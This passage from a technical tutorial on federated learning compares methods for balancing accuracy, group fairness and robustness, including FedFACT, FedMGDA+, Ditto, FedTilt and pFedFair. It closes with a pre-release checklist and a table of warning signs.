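Some good compromises can't be found with a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose another candidate model reaches 0.72 on accuracy and 0.91 on fairness. It is also Pareto-optimal, but it outscores the full group only if fairness has more than twice the weight of accuracy, and it outscores B and C only if fairness has less than 1.5 times the weight of accuracy. No weights satisfy both conditions. *AdaFed* (2024) states the general rule that weighted sums find only the Pareto-optimal points on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve.

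An operator can choose that model by setting a minimum level. If fairness has to be at least 0.90, the full group is excluded, and the new candidate is more accurate than B and C. Without the new candidate, the operator would have to give up 14 points of accuracy because the full group falls 0.03 short of the minimum. Before accepting that loss, the operator should check that the 0.03 isn't measurement error.

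FedFACT limits the overall gap and the gap within clients using penalties that grow while a gap exceeds its limit. One version changes the training, and the other adjusts the predictions of a trained model. Zhang and colleagues tested FedFACT with both limits set to zero. The table gives accuracy, the overall demographic parity gap and the gap at the worst client, all on test data.

| Data | FedAvg | FedFACT, during training | FedFACT, afterwards |
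|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), 2 clients | 69.7%, .277, .359 | 61.2%, .041, .073 | 67.3%, .014, .064 |
| ADULT, 5 clients | 84.5%, .177, .231 | 82.0%, .001, .040 | 82.7%, .013, .027 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the limited number of records. An operator who must keep the gap below .05 should therefore train with a stricter limit and check the result on held-out data. Adjusting the finished model preserved more accuracy, especially on COMPAS, but this method requires each person's group as an input for prediction.

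### Reducing a client's weight instead of removing it

The example's figures cover only the cases where A has full weight or is absent. Suppose that at half its usual weight, A provided three quarters of its accuracy gain and reduced fairness by only a third as much. The model would reach about 0.77 for accuracy and 0.92 for fairness, which meets the 0.90 minimum for fairness and is ten points more accurate than the model from B and C. This could happen if A holds kinds of cases that the others lack, since a few updates might be enough to learn them. But A at half weight could equally provide a quarter of the gain and do three quarters of the harm, in which case the model would reach about 0.70 for accuracy and 0.89 for fairness, missing the minimum.

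The operator has to train again with the new weight to find its effect. Interpolating between the known results can't show it, because predictions flip when a score crosses a threshold, so they don't change in proportion to a client's weight. Rebuilding models from saved updates isn't reliable either, because B and C computed those updates from global models that A had helped train at full weight.

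*Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control* (2026) tried a range of weights for a minority client in a clinical federation. Under FedAvg, where the minority's relative weight was about 0.03, its loss was 0.857 and the majority's was 0.985. At a weight of 2, the losses were 0.340 and 0.981. Above 10, the majority's loss rose past 1.6. The model trained with a weight of 2 had lower losses for both clients than FedAvg, so FedAvg was not on the Pareto frontier, although the paper places it at one end. Up to that weight, there was no trade-off between the clients. The experiment measured losses per client, and a sweep for group fairness or resilience could give different results.

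### Searching for Pareto-optimal models

Finding a Pareto-optimal model is NP-hard in general, as *FedCARE* (2026) notes, so most methods look for a Pareto-stationary one. At such a model, some weighted average of the clients' gradients is zero, so no small step lowers every client's loss. If the losses are not convex, as with neural networks, a much better model may still exist further away.

Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2020), in *FedMGDA+*, treat each client's loss as a separate objective. In every round, the server scales each client's update to length one, calls the result $\bar g_k$, and looks for the weights that make the combined update as short as possible:

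$$\min_{\lambda} \Bigl\| \sum_k \lambda_k \bar g_k \Bigr\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \lambda_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1,\quad |\lambda_k - \lambda_k^0| \le \varepsilon.$$

The $\lambda_k^0$ are the weights the server would otherwise use, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far it may depart from them, with $\varepsilon = 0$ giving the FedAvg weights. When $\varepsilon = 1$, the server can choose the weights freely, and a small enough step along the shortest combination lowers the loss of every participating client.

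For the two clients in the power-of-choice example, with losses $w^2$ and $4(w-3)^2$, any $w$ between 0 and 3 is Pareto-optimal, because moving it helps one client and harms the other. If the server is free to choose the weights and takes small steps without rescaling the gradients, the result depends on where training starts. Training that starts below 0 stops at 0, where client B has a loss of 36, and training that starts above 3 stops at 3, where client A has a loss of 9. The compromise also depends on $\varepsilon$. If the weights must stay within $\varepsilon = 0.1$ of equal weights, training stops at about 2.18 or 2.57, close to the best average at 2.4. But a run that starts at 0 then raises A's loss, so it is no longer guaranteed that no participant loses.

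In experiments on CIFAR-10, fewer clients got worse in each round under FedMGDA+ than under the other methods, and it had the highest average accuracy. Hu and colleagues also tested a client that added a constant to its reported loss. This skewed training under agnostic federated learning and q-FedAvg, which use the size of the loss, but had no effect on FedMGDA+, which uses only gradients. This result is weak evidence that FedMGDA+ resists Byzantine clients in general. If the server is free to choose the weights, an attacker can stop training by sending the negative of the honest clients' average gradient, which makes the shortest weighted combination of gradients zero, though a small $\varepsilon$ limits this effect.

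Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry (2025) point out in *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* that methods that return one arbitrary Pareto-stationary model give users no control over which compromise they get. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same objection to FedMGDA and adds that such methods need a lot of communication. The objection about communication hardly applies to FedMGDA+, in which each client sends one update per round, as in FedAvg.

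Client losses also leave out most of the qualities an operator may care about. Group fairness, for example, is calculated from counts of decisions, so it has no useful gradient. In their survey, Hartmann and colleagues describe a method by Mehrabi and colleagues that instead ranks clients on each quality using a validation set held by the server, then converts the ranks into weights. Hartmann and colleagues warn that such a set may breach clients' privacy requirements and that attackers could poison it. They list defence against malicious clients in multi-objective aggregation as an open problem.

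Another approach is to learn the whole trade-off curve. In *PraFFL* (2024), each client states how it wants to balance accuracy and group fairness, and a second network produces the parameters of a suitable model without further training. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, extend the idea with a method called HetPFL. For a preference $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$, it minimises the larger of

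$$\frac{\text{prediction loss}}{\lambda_1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\text{fairness loss}}{\lambda_2}.$$

A larger number therefore means the client tolerates more of that loss, which is easy to reverse by mistake. Unlike a weighted sum, this formula can reach points on any part of the curve.

Clients with different data have different curves, and Ye and Tang note that the best result for each client conflicts with the best result on the combined data. They compare methods by hypervolume, the area made up of all combinations of error and parity gap that are worse than those of at least one of a method's models. On ADULT, HetPFL scored .783 on the clients' own data and .846 on the combined data, compared with .766 and .750 for PraFFL. Both beat most methods that don't learn the curve, but Ye and Tang generated 1,000 models with each of these two, and extra models can increase the area but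 can't reduce it. HetPFL also requires clients to send the server processed features of their records at the end of training, which some hospitals would not allow.

*TrustFed* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single global model and searches for the learning rate and fairness penalty strength that give the best combinations of balanced accuracy and fairness. Its server estimates the overall gap by averaging the clients' reported gaps. This method fails for the two banks described earlier, where the gap was zero within each bank but 0.30 across both. The server should instead add up the clients' counts of approvals and applicants for each group and calculate the overall gap from the totals.

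### Separate models and Ditto

In the example with losses $w^2$ and $4(w-3)^2$, the clients conflict only because they share one parameter. If each had its own, both losses could be zero. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2021) argues that client fairness and protection from malicious clients also conflict because clients that differ must share one model. Weighting clients by loss makes the model follow corrupted clients, while robust rules discard unusual honest ones.

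Under Ditto, the server trains a global model $w^*$ as usual, and each client $k$ also trains a model $v_k$ of its own by minimising

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v_k - w^*\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the client's model close to the global one. With $\lambda = 0$ the client trains alone, and as $\lambda$ grows its model approaches the global model. In each round, a selected client trains a copy of the global model and sends back the update, then takes some training steps on its own model, which never leaves the client.

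For the two clients above, the global model under FedAvg is $w^* = 2.4$. With $\lambda = 1$, A's own model is 0.8 and its loss falls from 5.76 to 0.64. If attackers had pushed the global model to 10, A's model would be 3.33, with a loss of 11.1. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 would bring A's model back to 0.48, with a loss of 0.23. The global model helps a client with few records, which can't estimate its own best model well. This benefit shows up only on records that the client didn't train on, so $\lambda = 0$ would always look best from the losses above alone.

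Li and colleagues derive the best $\lambda$ for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number. Without attackers, it is $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a single record, $n$ is the number of records per client, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across clients. With this $\lambda$, clients rely more on the global model when they have few or noisy records, and less when their true values differ more. In this problem, the same $\lambda$ gives both the lowest average error and the most even results across clients.

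The early experiments were encouraging. Each cell below gives the average accuracy across honest clients, then the standard deviation in percentage points. "Loss-weighted" is TERM, a method related to q-FFL. Where the table lists wrong labels, half the clients have them. In the last column for each dataset, a fifth of the clients send greatly enlarged malicious updates.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST: clean | wrong labels | enlarged updates | FEMNIST: clean | wrong labels | enlarged updates |
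|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 91.1%, 8 | 85.5%, 10 | 55.1%, 13 | 80.4%, 11 | 72.7%, 12 | 31.4%, 13 |
| Loss-weighted | 90.9%, 7 | 63.7%, 13 | 60.1%, 12 | 80.9%, 11 | 56.2%, 13 | 29.9%, 11 |
| Each client alone | 87.6%, 10 | 87.6%, 11 | 87.4%, 10 | 62.8%, 15 | 62.7%, 14 | 62.0%, 14 |
| Ditto | 94.3%, 6 | 93.7%, 7 | 90.2%, 9 | 83.4%, 9 | 76.2%, 11 | 61.3%, 13 |

On clean data, Ditto was more accurate than a single model, and its accuracy varied less across clients. Under the strongest attack on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, it did no better than clients training alone, as expected when the global model is worthless. The set-up also helped Ditto, because clients chose $\lambda$ on their own validation data. Li and colleagues further assumed that each client could tell whether an attack was strong and adjust the values of $\lambda$ it considered.

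### Newer tests of personalised models

*FedTilt* tested Ditto in 2025 under a different kind of damage, with 30% of the pixels corrupted in 30% of the training images in every round. The cells again give accuracy and its standard deviation across clients.

| Data | FedAvg | Ditto | FedTilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 93.7%, 2.0 | 93.8%, 5.3 | 96.4%, 1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 95.8%, 4.0 | 34.8%, 24.4 | 96.0%, 3.2 |
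| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.2%, 4.6 | 74.2%, 9.4 | 85.2%, 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 81.7%, 2.3 | 52.7%, 4.7 | 82.0%, 2.2 |

Ditto protects a client by letting it rely on its own data when other clients are corrupt, which doesn't help when the client's own images are damaged. This can't fully explain Ditto's poor result, because plain FedAvg handled the same images. *FedTilt* reports that Ditto's loss was unstable in a similar test with Gaussian noise, so training itself may have failed. On MNIST, Ditto was the most accurate method with and without corruption.

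FedTilt also trains a model for each client, but replaces the average loss with a tilted one:

$$\frac{1}{t} \log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,t\,\ell_i}\Bigr).$$

If three records have losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, the third accounts for 69% of the weight in training when the tilt $t$ is 1, about 33% when $t$ is close to zero, and 10% when $t = -1$. A positive tilt therefore gives more weight to records the model handles poorly, while a negative tilt reduces the influence of outliers. FedTilt uses one tilt between the classes at a client and another within each class, so it can protect weak classes while reducing the influence of outliers inside them, though an outlier may be a rare but genuine case. According to the paper, the best fairness and the best robustness cannot be achieved together. FedTilt's best settings changed with the dataset and the kind of corruption. On corrupted data,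 its advantage over FedAvg was 2.9 points on MNIST but only 0.2 to 0.3 points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For group fairness, *pFedFair* argues that a single model is unsuitable if every client has to satisfy demographic parity. The lower bound in its proposition can't exceed zero when there are two groups, probably because of a misprint, but an extreme example supports the claim. Suppose every man in the records repaid a loan and no woman did. One bank has 80 men and 20 women, and another has 20 men and 80 women. A shared model that approves both sexes at the same rate is right half the time on average. With separate models, the first bank can approve everyone and the second can refuse everyone. Each then satisfies parity and is right 80% of the time, but separate models create a large gap between the sexes overall, because 80 of the 100 men and only 20 of the 100 women get a loan.

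pFedFair trains a global model for accuracy, and each client then trains a nearby model of its own with a fairness penalty. The table shows the client whose majority group differed from that of the federation, with accuracy followed by the paper's parity measure. As printed, that measure is twice the demographic parity gap used here.

| Training | ADULT | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no penalty | 85.1%, .188 | 65.8%, .291 |
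| One global model with the penalty | 81.9%, .104 | 63.8%, .155 |
| Client alone with the penalty | 81.9%, .037 | 63.0%, .045 |
| pFedFair | 84.7%, .031 | 65.4%, .051 |

*pFedFair* reduced the client's parity measure by more than 80% and its accuracy by 0.4 points, so most of the single fair model's accuracy loss came from sharing one model across clients. The other four clients on each dataset lost 0.5 to 0.8 points of accuracy compared with FedAvg. The paper did not report the overall gap across clients in this comparison.

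Personalisation has practical limits. A new hospital without labelled records gets only the global model, as do all clients if a regulator approves one fixed model for release. Ditto's clients must keep their own models between rounds, which makes little sense for phones that take part once. A phone can instead fine-tune the finished global model, but this worked less well under a strong attack. Separate models don't remove conflicts within a client's own data, such as the one between accuracy and demographic parity when groups have different base rates.

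### Single trust scores

Some operators will want one number for the whole federation. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) combines more than 30 metrics into one score, under six headings: privacy, robustness, fairness, explainability, accountability and federation (how the federation is designed). The tool also gives partial scores, which are more useful than the overall one.

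A useless model can get a high average score. The loan model tested earlier on ten applications scored 0.8 on accuracy, 0.4 on fairness, 0.7 on reliability and 0.5 on resilience, an average of 0.60. The model that approves everybody scored 0.5 on accuracy and 1 on each of the other three, an average of 0.875. In a wider score that includes accountability, better paperwork could offset a loss of fairness. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues sensibly let the combination vary with the situation, but two federations can then have the same score for entirely different reasons. A published total should come with the component scores, their weights and any minimum level that the model failed to meet.

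### Rewards that keep the right clients

Payments affect which clients stay, and therefore the model. Suppose the federation divides $30,000 among A, B and C in proportion to their Shapley values for accuracy. A gets about $16,700, B $7,700 and C $5,700. If taking part costs C $7,000, C leaves. Accuracy then falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, but fairness falls from 0.87 to 0.82, because C contributed more to fairness than A or B did.

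Paying equally for accuracy and fairness would give A $6,500, B $11,500 and C $12,000. If A's costs are $10,000, A leaves instead, and accuracy falls to 0.66. Both schemes use a defensible formula, but under each the federation loses a client it wanted to keep. The federation would do better to choose the group first, cover each member's costs, and use contribution scores only to share out what remains. It could do that here if B's costs were no more than $13,000.

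Money is only part of a client's reward. Hu and colleagues argue that fairness among clients largely determines whether they are willing to take part. A client that receives a worse model than its own has a reason to leave, whatever its score. Payments for fairness or resilience give clients a reason to misreport those scores, so the server should pay only for what it or an auditor can measure. Score differences smaller than the variation between training runs should not affect pay.

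### Checking a model before release

The operator should fix the minimum levels and the rate of exchange before seeing any results. Otherwise it's tempting to adjust them to suit a favourite model. The check can then go as follows:

1. **Reserve test records.** Every client sets aside records with true labels and group labels that nobody uses for training, scoring clients or tuning. One part is for choosing between candidates and the other for a single final test.
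2. **Repeat the training.** Train each candidate with at least five random seeds, and use the same seeds for all candidates. Report the spread as well as the average.
3. **Break down the results.** Report accuracy, fairness, reliability and resilience for each client, and accuracy and error rates for each group at each client. Calculate the overall fairness gap from combined counts, and print the scores of the best constant answer alongside.
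4. **Simulate attackers.** Let each client in turn act as the attacker, with the defence on and off. Include an attack on fairness that leaves accuracy almost unchanged and one that starts only near the end of training. Repeat the run with the attacking client absent, to separate the attack's damage from the loss of that client's data.
5. **Retrain without disputed clients.** Compare full weight, reduced weight and removal. This also works with secure aggregation, because the server never needs to see individual updates.
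6. **Test the chosen model once** on the records kept for the end. If it fails a minimum level, going back to try the next candidate on the same records makes a lucky pass more likely, so a second attempt needs new records.

Group labels alone aren't enough if the groups are small. When a model approves about half of each group, the measured parity gap has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.25\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)},$$

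where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test records in the two groups. With 100 in each, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 0.14, so nobody can verify a limit of 0.05. With 1,000 in each it is still 0.04. The equal opportunity difference needs even more, because only people who deserved the favourable outcome count. A federation of 40 hospitals should also expect about two false alarms from tests at the 5% level, even if the model is fair at all of them. Hospitals with too few records can combine theirs with those of similar hospitals, or report that the result is uncertain.

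If clients will use personalised models, each model needs its own check, and someone has to combine the models' decisions to calculate the overall gap. If no candidate meets the minimum levels, the operator can change the local training, collect more data or decide not to release a model.

Some patterns in the results point to particular causes:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
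| Fairness, reliability and resilience are all near 1, but accuracy is no better than the best constant answer | the model gives almost everyone the same answer | balanced accuracy and the share of each answer |
| Average accuracy is steady, but one class or client gets much worse | a filter is rejecting a client with rare data | retrain with the filter off |
| Fairness drops in the last few rounds while accuracy holds | a late fairness attack | compare saved versions of the model, then retrain without the suspected client |
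| The overall gap is small but some clients have large ones | opposite biases cancel out | set limits within clients as well |
| The gap is small on training records but not on test records | the model has memorised its training data, or the test groups are too small | more held-out records and a stricter limit in training |
| Client rankings change from seed to seed | the differences between scores are mostly noise | treat the clients as tied |
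| A personalised model does worse than training alone | a corrupted global model, or too large a $\lambda$ | a smaller $\lambda$, including zero |
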